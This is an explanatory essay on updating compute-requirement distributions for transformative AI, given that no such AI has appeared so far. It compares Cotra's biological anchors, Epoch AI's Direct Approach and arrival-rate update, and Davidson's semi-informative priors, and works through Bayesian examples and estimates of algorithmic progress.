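# Updating estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI on its absence so far

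## What is a compute-requirement distribution, and why does the absence of transformative AI bear on it?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several researchers have tried to forecast its arrival using the amount of computation that goes into training an AI system, which they can measure. They count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They write ten to the 25th power as 1e25 and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude (OOM).

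A compute-requirement distribution is a probability distribution over how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with a given year's algorithms. The true requirement is a single number, but nobody knows it, so a forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible values. Someone who puts 10% of the probability below 1e26 FLOP thinks a training run of 1e26 FLOP has a 10% chance of being enough.

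Companies have trained models with 1e25 to 5e26 FLOP, and no change comparable to the Industrial Revolution has followed. When forecasters first made the two distributions described below, both included some probability that transformative AI would require that much compute or less. How much of that probability should the forecasters now remove?

### What counts as transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI goes back to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that in 2016 Karnofsky used the term for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

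Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, expressed this as a growth rate. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she explained that TAI makes economic growth ten times faster, raising it from about 3% a year to about 30%, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that for a model trained in 2020 to meet this definition, the economy would have had to double by about 2024. The model would need either to take over a wide range of jobs or to speed up research on some other transformative technology by much more than tenfold.

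Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses a looser definition with no growth figure. In its 2023 forecasting model, it defined TAI as AI that would bring about a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution if widely deployed. An AI model could therefore qualify before anyone had deployed it widely, and so before any growth appeared in the statistics. The same is true of Cotra's working proxy, a single trained model that would set off the transition once many copies of it were running.

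The choice of definition probably had little effect on the compute estimates. Epoch AI's visual summary of Cotra's report suggests that she would probably have used the same estimates under a somewhat different definition. The definition matters more when judging whether TAI is already here.

### From a requirement to a date

A compute-based forecast combines an estimate of how much compute TAI needs with an estimate of when some developer can afford that much. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky) estimates that in 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost something like a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. But compute gets cheaper and budgets grow, so at some point a developer will be able to afford it.

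Three trends drive the affordability side. Money spent on the largest training run, multiplied by FLOP per dollar, gives physical compute, the operations that the machines really carry out. Algorithms improve as well, so the same hardware achieves more each year. Multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year gives effective compute:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

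According to Epoch's summary, Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these trends raise effective compute by roughly 0.4 OOM a year, or tenfold every two and a half years.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the largest affordable run in 2025 is 1e27 effective FLOP, and considers only three possible compute requirements.

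| Requirement (FLOP) | Probability | Year it becomes affordable | Chance of TAI by that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e29 | 20% | 2030 | 20% |
| 1e31 | 50% | 2035 | 70% |
| 1e35 | 30% | 2045 | 100% |

The median date is 2035, when the running total passes 50%. Real forecasts replace the three rows with a continuous curve and let the trends slow. Cotra capped spending on a single run at 1% of the largest country's GDP and had compute prices level off after falling six more OOM. Epoch's model repeatedly draws random values for every input and calculates the share of draws in which effective compute has exceeded the requirement by a given year.

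Cotra's calculation gave about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Epoch's defaults gave 57% by 2030, with a median of 2029, though Epoch warned readers not to take this as its staff's all-things-considered view. The two models share the same basic arithmetic but differ in both the requirement and the trends.

Both models also assume that compute is what holds TAI back. Cotra told Filan that TAI could come sooner than her model implied if many specialised systems together did the job of one big one, or later if developers could pay for the computation but lacked the data or the training environments. The second possibility complicates the update as well as the forecast, because a lack of data would prevent TAI even if the compute requirement were low.

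### Cotra's six biological anchors

Cotra had no transformative model to measure, so she looked to the human brain, the one system known to have produced general intelligence. She started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second, roughly one operation each time a synapse fires. The compute needed to "train" a brain depends on whether training means one person's childhood and youth or the whole of animal evolution, and those two estimates are 17 OOM apart. Cotra also made estimates based on how neural networks learn, which fall between these two.

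For these she assumed a model running at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's rate, since human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. (A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second.) The training cost is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), and K × P^α is the number of examples needed to set them, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon: how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For a model that predicts the next word, H is a moment; for one that plays a ten-minute game and learns only at the end who won, it is up to ten minutes. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. With the other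 terms fixed, a thousandfold longer horizon means a thousandfold more compute, and she split this family into three anchors accordingly.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, raised by about 3 OOM for less efficient methods | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-scale network, horizon around 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
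| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes (7.5e8) | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-scale network, horizon around 9 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-scale network, horizon around a year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than all of these | None of the anchors suffices | none | 10% |

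These figures come from the text of Cotra's report. Epoch's summary gives medians of 1e32 for the short horizon, 1e33 for the genome and 1e37 for the long horizon, with weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long. Differences of one OOM or less are small compared with the width of the whole distribution, which Cotra put at about 22 OOM.

She chose the weights by judgement, and told Filan that this was the most subjective part of the exercise and drew nearly all the criticism. Some readers were convinced that the lifetime anchor would work, and others that nothing short of evolution would. When she tried equal weights as a check, the median barely moved, but the probability of TAI within five or ten years, which is the part of the distribution that the absence of TAI affects, changed quite a lot.

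The table's lifetime row already includes an update on the absence of TAI. The anchor's raw median was 1e27, but Cotra raised it to 1e28 and lowered the anchor's weight because nobody had built TAI by 2020 with the compute that was already cheap. Anyone who updates the table again should avoid counting the absence of TAI up to 2020 twice.

### Epoch's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, thought the biological anchors had too many free parameters and were hard to test. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from language models. As such a model grows, its errors in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) fall along a regular curve, a scaling law:

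L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average error, or loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, and this α is unrelated to Cotra's. E is the lowest possible loss, which remains because no model could predict human text perfectly. The gap between L and E is the evidence per token that an ideal judge gains about whether a person or the model wrote a passage. If the gap is 0.01 in natural-log units, a judge who starts undecided and wants 99% confidence needs log(99), or about 4.6 units of evidence, which takes roughly 460 tokens. A human judge who picks up evidence fifty times more slowly needs about 23,000 tokens.

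A researcher can choose how long a text must be before an expert can reliably tell that a machine wrote it, then use the scaling law to estimate the compute required. Epoch's default was an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on the length of a scientific paper, on the view that a model whose papers pass for real ones could probably automate research. This estimate is a soft upper bound. If experts cannot tell a model's work from a colleague's, the model is presumably as competent as the colleague, but a model can also be competent without imitating people, as when a program plays superb Go in a style no human would. Somebody may also find a method that needs less compute than imitating people.

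A forecaster still has to decide how far below the bound the real requirement sits. Epoch compressed its distribution toward 1e25 FLOP, shrinking distances on the log scale to five sevenths of their original size. In a comment under the post *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, its author took a few orders of magnitude off the original distribution and got one centred on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. If that distribution is normal on the log scale, about two thirds of the probability lies between 1e29 and 1e35 FLOP.

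Barnett and Besiroglu concluded that an update was necessary because their distribution, even as an upper bound, gave non-negligible probability to compute levels below 1e25 FLOP, which developers had already reached.

### Searching and not finding

The tool for the update is Bayes' rule, which their ideal judge also applies token by token. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

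The Bayes factor is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. These probabilities are called likelihoods.

Suppose a camper has lost her phone. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in the tent, 30% that it is in the car and 20% that it fell on the trail. She searches the tent, which is so messy that she would find the phone only 80% of the time if it were there, and finds nothing. The likelihood of an empty search is 0.2 if the phone is in the tent and 1 if it is in the car or on the trail. The Bayes factor for car against tent is therefore 5, so the odds of car to tent rise from 3:5 to 3:1. After rescaling to sum to one, the probabilities are about 17% for the tent, 50% for the car and 33% for the trail.

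Finding nothing in the tent was evidence against it, and how strong that evidence was depended on how thoroughly she searched. If she had emptied every pocket and sleeping bag, the tent's probability would have dropped to zero. A quick glance with a 20% chance of finding the missing item if it was there would have lowered that probability only from 50% to 44%. In both cases, the odds of the car against the trail would have stayed at 3 to 2, because she had searched neither.

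Each large training run is like a search over possible compute requirements. A single run covers many of them, since 1e26 FLOP is more than enough if the requirement is 1e24 or 1e25. If the requirement is 1e33, we should expect no TAI in 2026, so the likelihood of its absence is essentially 1. If the requirement is 1e24, the absence is surprising, because many companies have used that much compute and would have profited enormously from success.

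The absence of transformative AI is weaker evidence against low compute requirements if developers might have had enough compute but used the wrong data or training method. A forecaster who sets the likelihood of this absence at zero for every requirement below some level assumes that developers would certainly have succeeded by now if the requirement were that low. One who sets it at 0.2 keeps a fifth of the original weight on those requirements before rescaling. Cotra and Epoch set these likelihoods differently.

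## How have forecasters cut the low end of their distributions?

Write L(T) for the likelihood of the absence of TAI if the true requirement is T FLOP. Applied to the whole distribution at once, Bayes' rule gives

updated probability of T = prior probability of T × L(T) ÷ average of L

where the average runs over the whole prior. If L averages 0.9, the update removes 10% of the probability and scales up the rest to fill the gap.

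An invented distribution makes the forecasters' choices of L easier to compare. Suppose a forecaster's median estimate is that TAI would take 1e31 FLOP, and the probability around that median follows a bell curve on the log scale with a standard deviation of 4 OOM. This example prior is nobody's actual forecast. About two thirds of its probability lies between 1e27 and 1e35 FLOP, and its low end looks like this:

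| Level of compute (FLOP) | Probability that the requirement is lower |
|---|---|
| 1e23 | 2.3% |
| 1e25 | 6.7% |
| 1e26 | 10.6% |
| 1e27 | 15.9% |
| 1e29 | 30.9% |

### A hard cut

The simplest choice is truncation, which sets L to 0 below some cut point and to 1 above it. With a cut point of 1e26 FLOP, the example prior loses about 11% of its probability. The new median is the level of compute with half of the remaining 89.4%, or 44.7% of the original probability, above it. That level is about 3e31 FLOP, half an OOM above the old median. If effective compute grows by 0.4 OOM a year, this delays the median date by about sixteen months.

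The change is small because the example prior put little probability below the cut. A forecaster whose median was 1e27 would see a much bigger shift.

Truncation also treats a requirement of 9e25 FLOP as impossible and one of 1.1e26 FLOP as no less likely than before, although the two differ by about a fifth. The run at 1e26 FLOP is nearly as strong evidence against the second as against the first.

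### Cotra's graded cut

Cotra softened this edge when she made her own update in July 2020. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019 was AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, at about 1e23 FLOP. She argued that if that much compute or a few OOM more were enough for TAI, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least models with massive economic effects. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million, and she thought AI companies would have spent far more if they had expected a substantial profit. (Whether they would have recognised the opportunity is a separate question.)

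She treated any requirement below 1e23 FLOP as ruled out, assumed no evidence against any requirement above 1e27, and interpolated between the two on the log scale. If the interpolation is a straight line, a requirement keeps 25% of its probability at 1e24 FLOP, 50% at 1e25 and 75% at 1e26. The costs below are scaled up from AlphaStar's price.

| Requirement (FLOP) | L(T) | Cost at AlphaStar's price |
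|---|---|---|
| 1e23 or less | 0 | up to $1 million |
| 1e24 | 0.25 | $10 million |
| 1e25 | 0.5 | $100 million |
| 1e26 | 0.75 | $1 billion |
| 1e27 or more | 1 | $10 billion or more |

The middle row implies that if $100 million of compute had been enough for TAI in 2020, there was an even chance that somebody would already have succeeded. Cotra did not present it that way, and she called the whole procedure a loose approximation to a Bayesian update. But each row implies a probability that companies would already have found TAI at that price, and a reader who disagrees can change the numbers one at a time.

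This graded cut removes about 7% of the probability in the example prior and moves the median to 2.4e31 FLOP. It removes less than the hard cut at 1e26 because it keeps part of the probability between 1e23 and 1e26. About 4% of the updated distribution still lies below 1e26 FLOP, a level that developers have since passed.

Anyone repeating the procedure today would have to move the slope up and also shorten it, because its top marks the most compute a company could pay for. A company in 2020 could have spent a thousand times what AlphaStar cost, but no company can spend a thousand times what today's largest runs cost. Suppose the bottom moved from 1e23 to 5e26 FLOP, the size of those runs, and the top rose by the same factor, to 5e30. The cut would remove 29% of the example prior. But at Epoch AI's estimate of 4e17 FLOP per dollar for 2023 hardware, 5e30 FLOP would cost more than $12 trillion,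 and the fact that no company has spent that much is no evidence about whether a run of that size would work.

### Why an anchor loses weight as well as probability

Cotra applied the cut to each of her six anchors. It removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor and less than 5% of each of the others.

Scaling each anchor back up to 100% and then mixing them in the old proportions would be a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives the lifetime anchor a weight of 10% and the other anchors a total of 90%, and the cut removes 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and nothing from the others. If the forecaster rescales only inside the lifetime anchor, that anchor keeps its full 10% weight. The probability removed from its low end moves to its high end, which treats the absence of TAI as no evidence against the anchor.

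But the lifetime anchor predicted something that did not happen. It gave a substantial chance that a cheap run would already have worked, and the other anchors gave almost none. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies each anchor's weight by the share of its probability that survived:

new weight ∝ old weight × surviving share

In the example, the lifetime anchor's weight falls from 10% to 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%. Truncating the whole mixture in one step gives the same result.

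Cotra made this point herself and warned that her graphs did not show it. Her plotting software rescaled every curve to the same area, so the truncated lifetime anchor looked narrower and taller but did not appear to have lost any probability. She allowed for the loss informally when she set the weights.

Cotra's report gives two different figures for how much probability the lifetime anchor loses. The first is about 30%, which lowers the anchor's odds by a factor of about 1.4. A few pages later, the report describes the same update as "almost a factor of ~2", which would require a loss of nearly half. The 30% figure fits the rest of the report better. Cotra gave the anchor a median of about 1e27 FLOP, a spread of about 5 OOM and a longer tail on the high side. A symmetrical bell curve with that median and spread would lose about 35% to her graded cut, and the skew should reduce this somewhat.

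The discrepancy matters little for the forecast. With a factor of 2, the 10% weight in the example would fall to about 5% instead of 7%. Cotra settled on 5%, but she had other reasons to distrust the anchor. Machine-learning models need many more examples than people do. She estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Neither was transformative. Her report doesn't show how much of the reduction to 5% comes from the absence of TAI and how much from these comparisons.

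### Epoch AI's arrival rate

Cotra chose her slope by hand, while Epoch AI derived its likelihood from a model of how discoveries happen. The model treats the arrival of TAI as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at random at some average rate. If that rate is r per year, the probability of seeing no events in t years is exp(−r × t).

In Epoch AI's version the rate depends on how much compute developers are using:

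r = k × C^0.3

Here C is the compute of the largest training run and k is an unknown constant. Epoch AI fixed the exponent at 0.3 and updated its beliefs about k. To connect k with the requirement T, it defined T as the scale of compute at which one would expect TAI to arrive in one year. That means a rate of 1 per year when C equals T, so k must be 1 ÷ T^0.3, and the rate becomes

r = (C ÷ T)^0.3

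Each year without TAI multiplies the likelihood by another factor of exp(−r). Over a series of training runs, the factors combine into

L(T) = exp(−sum of [years at C × (C ÷ T)^0.3])

This formula is an interpretation of a footnote in which Epoch AI describes the method in words, and it has not been checked here against Epoch AI's published code. The footnote's use of "expect" is somewhat ambiguous. If it meant an even chance of arrival within the year, every rate would be multiplied by 0.69, and the likelihoods below would be somewhat higher.

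Epoch AI used a run history with three entries: eight years at 1e17 FLOP, two years at 1e23 and one year at 1e25. If the true requirement were 1e25 FLOP, the eight years at 1e17 would contribute 8 × (1e17 ÷ 1e25)^0.3, or about 0.03. The two years at 1e23 would contribute 0.50, and the year at 1e25 would contribute 1. The total is 1.53, so the chance of reaching 2023 without TAI would have been exp(−1.53), or about 22%.

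The last column below adds one year at 5e26 FLOP and leaves the rest of the history alone.

| Requirement (FLOP) | L(T), Epoch AI's 2023 history | L(T) with one more year at 5e26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 0.002 | below 0.0001 |
| 1e25 | 0.22 | 0.008 |
| 1e26 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 1e27 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 1e28 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 1e30 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 1e31 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The extra year sharply reduces the low end of the distribution, raising the Bayes factor for a requirement of 1e30 against one of 1e25 from about 4 to about 100.

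These figures count plain FLOP. Better algorithms would make the newer runs worth more than 5e26 in 2023 terms and the update correspondingly stronger.

On the example prior, the 2023 history removes about 15% of the probability and moves the median to about 5e31 FLOP. Adding the year at 5e26 FLOP raises the share removed to about 25% and the median to nearly 2e32 FLOP. This soft update removes more than twice as much probability as the hard cut at 1e26 FLOP, though it doesn't completely rule out any amount of compute.

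This is because nearly half of the probability that the update removes belongs to requirements above 5e26 FLOP, which no training run has reached (see the lower half of the table). Even a requirement of 1e28 FLOP, twenty times the largest run in the history, loses almost half its probability before rescaling.

### What the exponent does

This happens because the exponent is low. Raising compute tenfold only doubles the arrival rate, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and cutting compute tenfold only halves it. A developer with 1% of the required compute would still have about a 22% chance of building TAI in a year, and one with 0.01% would have about a 6% chance.

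The exponent affects how much probability the update removes, although Epoch AI writes that it "merely determines the smoothing of the update". With an exponent of 1 and the same run history, including the year at 5e26 FLOP, the update would remove about 16% of the example prior instead of 25%. A requirement of 1e28 FLOP would keep 95% of its probability before rescaling, instead of 55%. As the exponent increases, the update approaches a hard cut at the largest run, which would remove 14%.

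An exponent of 0.3 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Epoch AI's model. In the update, it gives runs well below T a real chance of producing TAI, so their failure is evidence against that value of T. But when the model calculates the date of TAI, it drops the random arrivals and assumes that TAI arrives in the year when effective compute exceeds T, so runs below T have no chance.

These two meanings differ greatly. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.4 OOM a year toward some requirement T. Under the update's arrival rate, the yearly rates add up to about 3.6 by the time compute reaches T, so the probability of still having no TAI is exp(−3.6), or less than 3%. The median arrival would be about six years earlier, when compute was still 2.4 OOM short of T.

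Updating on the arrival rate but forecasting with the threshold overstates how much the failures so far should delay the forecast. A forecaster who believes the arrival rate should also use it for the forecast, which would give earlier dates. If they believe the threshold instead, a failed run at 5e26 gives them no reason to lower the probability of a requirement of 1e28. An exponent of 1 brings the two models much closer together. At the same growth rate, there would be a 50% chance of arrival before compute reached 0.2 OOM below T.

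### The five-sevenths rescaling

The squeeze that Epoch AI applied to its distribution around 1e25 FLOP has nothing to do with the absence of TAI. It turns the Direct Approach's soft upper bound into a central estimate, and Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few OOM too high if current methods stay dominant. In symbols, the squeeze is

new exponent = 25 + 5/7 × (old exponent − 25)

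A requirement of 1e32 FLOP becomes 1e30, and one of 1e39 becomes 1e35. Requirements below 1e25 move up, so 1e18 becomes 1e20. The squeeze moves no requirement across 1e25, so the share of probability below that point stays the same.

The update raises the median, and the rescaling lowers it by more. The example prior illustrates the sizes of these effects, although it is not an upper bound, so a forecaster who held it would have no reason to rescale it. Epoch AI's 2023 update raises the prior's median from 1e31 to about 5e31 FLOP. Rescaling afterwards, the order in which Epoch AI describes the two steps, lowers the median to between 6e29 and 7e29 FLOP. The rescaling also raises the probability that the requirement lies between 1e25 and 1e27 FLOP, near the levels that developers have just tried, from about 5% to about 10%.

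The squeeze alone lowers the median, so a reader who sees only the final distribution could easily conclude that Epoch AI had treated the absence of TAI as evidence for a lower requirement.

Epoch AI's change log for August 2023 also records a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of simulations. Under the threshold rule, TAI arrives immediately in any such simulation, so even a few of them raise the probability of TAI in the next year or two.

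### Counting failures without a requirement

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, updated on the absence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) without estimating how much compute it would need. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Epoch AI, reviewing the main forecasts, separates models that use detailed information about compute and algorithms from models that rely on broad base rates, and Davidson's model is of the second kind.

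As Epoch AI explains in its guide to Davidson's report, the model treats each calendar year as an attempt to build AGI. Every attempt has the same probability of success, p, but nobody knows what p is. A long run of failures suggests that p is small. The classic formula for this situation is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with an even chance of success on the first attempt, and that is far too high for AGI. Davidson used a generalised version with a first-trial probability that the forecaster chooses. After n failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is

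1 ÷ (1/f + n/v)

where f is the first-trial probability and v is the number of "virtual successes". The smaller v is, the faster each failure drags the estimate down.

Suppose the first-trial probability f is 1 in 300, v is 1, and the count of failures begins in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 364. By 2026 there had been 70, and the chance was 1 in 370. Six more years without AGI lowered the yearly chance by less than 2% of its value. If f were 1 in 50, the same six years would have lowered it by 5%, from 1 in 114 to 1 in 120.

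The start date also matters because it determines the number of failures. If the forecaster with the 1-in-50 estimate counted only from 2000, they would give a 1-in-76 chance for 2026.

Davidson also tried counting attempts in researcher-years and in growth of the compute used to develop AI. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

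The method is closest to Cotra's and Epoch AI's when it counts attempts in compute, but it differs from them in that each failure slightly lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds. Suppose one attempt is a tenfold increase in the largest training run, and the first attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success. The chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds is then 1 in 23 after three failures and 1 in 26 after six.

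With the example prior, by contrast, each failure below 1e31 FLOP raises the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute will succeed, because the forecaster thinks the requirement is probably somewhere around that level. If the forecaster makes a hard cut at each level as developers pass it, the chance that the next tenfold increase will succeed is 1.8% after 1e23 FLOP has failed, 5.9% after 1e26, and 16.5% after 1e30.

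Six failed tenfold increases in compute therefore have different implications in the two models. Under the example prior, they are expected progress toward transformative AI, while in Davidson's model they are evidence that it is harder to reach than it seemed. Which model to use depends on whether the forecaster trusts the anchors or scaling laws that put the median at 1e31. A forecaster who gives those estimates no weight is left with something like Davidson's rule.

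### Does time at a given level of compute matter?

The methods that use a requirement give these results when applied to the example prior. The last column assumes effective compute grows by 0.4 OOM a year.

| Method | Probability removed | Left below 1e26 FLOP | Rise in median | Delay to median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut at 1e26 | 11% | 0% | 0.5 OOM | 1.3 years |
| Cotra's graded cut, 1e23 to 1e27 | 7% | 4% | 0.4 OOM | 0.9 years |
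| Epoch AI's rate, 2023 history | 15% | 2% | 0.7 OOM | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI's rate, plus one year at 5e26 | 25% | 0.2% | 1.2 OOM | 3.1 years |

Some of the differences in this table come from the dates of the updates. Cotra made hers in 2020, when the largest training run she considered was AlphaStar. But the methods would also respond differently to the same events, because only some of them take the passage of time into account.

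Suppose the largest training runs stayed at 5e26 FLOP for five more years and nobody built TAI. A hard cut would not change, because it depends only on the size of the largest run. Cotra's rule would not change automatically either, but a forecaster using it might reasonably steepen the slope because companies would have had longer to find a way to build TAI with that much compute.

Under Epoch AI's rule, the likelihood for a requirement of 1e27 FLOP would fall from 0.30 to about 0.005, and the likelihood for 1e31 would fall from 0.93 to 0.72. The result of Davidson's rule would fall only from 1 in 370 to 1 in 375 (with the first set of inputs) if the forecaster counted calendar years, and would not change if the forecaster counted growth in compute.

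Suppose instead that a company jumps to 1e29 FLOP tomorrow and there is still no TAI three months later. A forecaster who moved the hard cut up to 1e29 would have to remove 31% of the example prior at once. Under Epoch AI's rule, a requirement of 1e29 would keep 78% of its current relative weight and a requirement of 1e27 would keep 37%.

Epoch AI's rule handles both cases more sensibly than Cotra's cut. Developers with enough compute may still need time to find the right data and training method, so three months of failure should count for less as evidence than three years. Epoch AI's rule accounts for this, but the cut does so only if the forecaster redraws it.

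However, the formula gives surprisingly little weight to compute relative to time. With an exponent of 0.3, one year at 5e26 FLOP counts as much as 3.2 years at 1e25, despite using fifty times the compute. Long periods at low compute therefore lower the chance of a high requirement more than they plausibly should. With an exponent of 1, the same year would count as much as fifty years at 1e25. That seems more accurate for a requirement of 1e28, which the smaller runs hardly tested.

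The formula also counts years but not attempts, so one laboratory working alone at 1e25 FLOP produces the same update as ten competing laboratories. Cotra's argument relies on many well-resourced companies each having been able to make the investment. A forecaster could add this to Epoch AI's rule by letting the arrival rate rise with the number of laboratories at the frontier. That would strengthen the update for recent years, when more companies have trained models at this scale, and weaken it for the years when only one or two could.

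## How much of the range have existing models tested?

Every method of cutting the low end of the range starts from the compute that developers have already used. The usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about 2e25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which is usually estimated at about 4.6e26. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5e26 in the largest training run that Epoch AI lists.

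Newer models have not always used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

Epoch AI appears to have published no such estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. Its recent *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the total computing capacity that each of five developers uses, which doesn't reveal the size of any single run. A forum user's rough calculation on the LessWrong page for *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos and another model known as Spud at about 1e27 FLOP. It assumes a 300-megawatt cluster of about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips performing 4e20 operations per second in total. Three months of that at 40% utilisation comes to 1.3e27 FLOP. Because this is one person's arithmetic, 5e26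 is the safer figure for a cut point, and raising it to 1e27 would barely change the update.

### Converting to 2020 algorithms

Algorithmic progress matters much more than that factor of two. Cotra's anchors estimate the compute needed for TAI with 2020 algorithms, and a training run in 2025 achieves what would have taken much more compute in 2020.

Suppose that TAI would have needed 1e29 FLOP in 2020, and that better algorithms have cut the requirement threefold every year since. By 2025 it would have fallen by a factor of 243, to about 4e26, and Grok 4's 5e26 would have been enough. A forecaster who cuts the 2020 distribution at 5e26 leaves the probability of 1e29 untouched, even though Grok 4 tested it. The cut belongs at the run's effective compute:

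cut point in 2020 terms = physical compute × (yearly gain)^(years since 2020)

The table applies this to 5e26 FLOP in 2025. The last two columns use a hard cut on the example prior (median 1e31 FLOP, standard deviation 4 OOM).

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Cut point in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Probability removed | New median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (physical compute) | 5e26 | 14% | 5e31 |
| 1.3x (Cotra: requirement halves every 2.5 years) | 2e27 | 18% | 8e31 |
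| 3x | 1.2e29 | 32% | 4e32 |
| 6x | 4e30 | 46% | 3e33 |

Counting only physical compute, the cut is 20 times lower than the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor (1e28 FLOP). With algorithmic progress at the rate Cotra assumed, it is still five times lower. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, the cut is twelve times higher than that median, and at 6x a year it is within a factor of three of the median of her short-horizon anchor (1e31 FLOP).

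Cotra gave 5% of the weight to the lifetime anchor and 20% to the short-horizon anchor, so a forecaster who accepts the 6x figure has to reconsider about 25% of her distribution instead of 5%. The genome anchor's median is still almost three orders of magnitude away, and the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, is further away.

The correction also increases the effect of Epoch AI's softer rule, which counts runs below the requirement as partial tests. With the same history converted at 3x a year, the rule would remove about 42% of the example prior instead of 25%.

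The cut point also moves quickly. If the forum estimate of 1e27 FLOP for 2026 is right, one more year at 6x would put the cut point at about 5e31, above the median of the example prior, and would remove 57% of the probability. At 3x, it would remove 39%.

The number of years in the formula depends on the base year. The Direct Approach distribution (centred on 1e32 FLOP, standard deviation 3 OOM) is stated for 2023 algorithms, so it needs only two years of conversion. A cut at 5e26 FLOP would remove 4% of the distribution without conversion, 7% with conversion at 3x a year, and 11% at 6x.

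Cotra's base year is less secure. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that she estimated a machine's efficiency from the brain's by assuming a penalty of about 2.5 OOM, give or take one. She based the penalty on comparisons between human and natural designs, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and he thought they would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

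If he is right, the label "2020 algorithms" is partly arbitrary. Someone who had written the same report in 2025 would have made no conversion and cut at 5e26. This objection applies only to the anchors that depend on the penalty. Because of it, I would treat the converted cut points as uncertain by at least an order of magnitude, but I would still convert them rather than go back to physical compute, because algorithms have clearly improved since 2020.

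### How fast have algorithms improved?

Cotra's slow rate came mostly from one study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years for TAI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), the blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective on her report, quotes her warning that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

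Later estimates of algorithmic progress are all higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the measurement to recent models. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability score C depends on its training compute F as

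C = k × ln(F) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in the same family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x a year.

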